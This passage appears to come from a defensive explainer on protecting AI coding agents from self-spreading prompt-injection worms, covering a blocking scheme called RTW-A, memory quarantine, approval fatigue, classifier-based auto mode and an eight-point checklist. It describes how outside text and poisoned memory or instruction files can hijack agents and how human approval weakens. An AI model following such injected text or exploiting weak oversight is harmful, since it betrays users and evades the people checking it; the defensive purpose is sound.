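- The agent cannot change its core instruction files while it is running. Only an administrator can update them.
- The software keeps track of files that contain outside material and won't load them back into an agent that still has dangerous powers.
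- New memories go into a holding area. Only short entries in a fixed format can move into the memory that the agent loads automatically, and free-form instructions cannot.
- After the agent reads a web page or a stranger's message, it can still summarise or analyse it, but the software refuses risky actions or asks a person first. Risky actions include sending messages and running commands.

In tests on one agent framework, RTW-A blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated. They also proved that a worm cannot complete its cycle if the software intercepts every relevant action and tracks outside material without mistakes. Real software may not meet these conditions.

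Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued normally, but they published no success rates, delays or counts of legitimate actions refused. Approvals could be a heavy burden for some users. An assistant that reads email and writes replies would need approval for nearly every reply, because each one follows an outside message.

### The limits of human approval

People stop paying close attention to permission requests when they see too many, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". It found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove inattention, but a malicious request would arrive among many that users were right to accept.

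Approvals also take time. *AgentWorm* describes an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on them and then loosened the settings. At that rate, a team of 50 would spend 17 to 25 hours a day in total, but this was one person's complaint and other teams may need far less time. Another user reported that permanently approving one harmless command had accidentally approved far more.

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of most permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the new default for the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. The classifier may catch more than a tired person would, but using it leaves part of the decision to a model that can make mistakes.

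Human approval is likely to work best for rare and important actions. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands a day, but it seldom needs to release a package or rewrite its own instructions. A person who sees one such request a week has a reasonable chance of noticing if nobody asked for the action.

### A checklist for organisations

The order below favours measures that work against both malicious code and malicious text without anyone having to recognise the attack.

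1. **Remove publishing credentials from machines where agents run.** Release from a separate pipeline, with a person's approval, and limit each agent's GitHub access to the project it is working on.
2. **Isolate the agent.** Sandbox its file tools as well as its shell, and put plugins, hooks and tool servers inside a virtual machine if the sandbox doesn't cover them.
3. **Lock instruction files, hooks and shared skills.** Make them read-only for agents, and have a person review every change.
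4. **Fix versions and delay routine updates.** Use lockfiles for packages, record the exact source and version of each skill, and let urgent security fixes through. For models, request one exact version and prefer the safetensors format.
5. **Keep an inventory of skills, packages and services.** Include what each skill brings in through others, and record which machines use it.
6. **Check new skills before installing them.** Reject those that fail, but don't treat a pass as proof of safety.
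7. **Add written safety rules.** They cost almost nothing and stop some attacks, but no other protection should depend on them.
8. **Prepare for an infection.** Keep backups out of the agent's reach, and disconnect an infected machine before cancelling its tokens, because some worms delete files when a token stops working.
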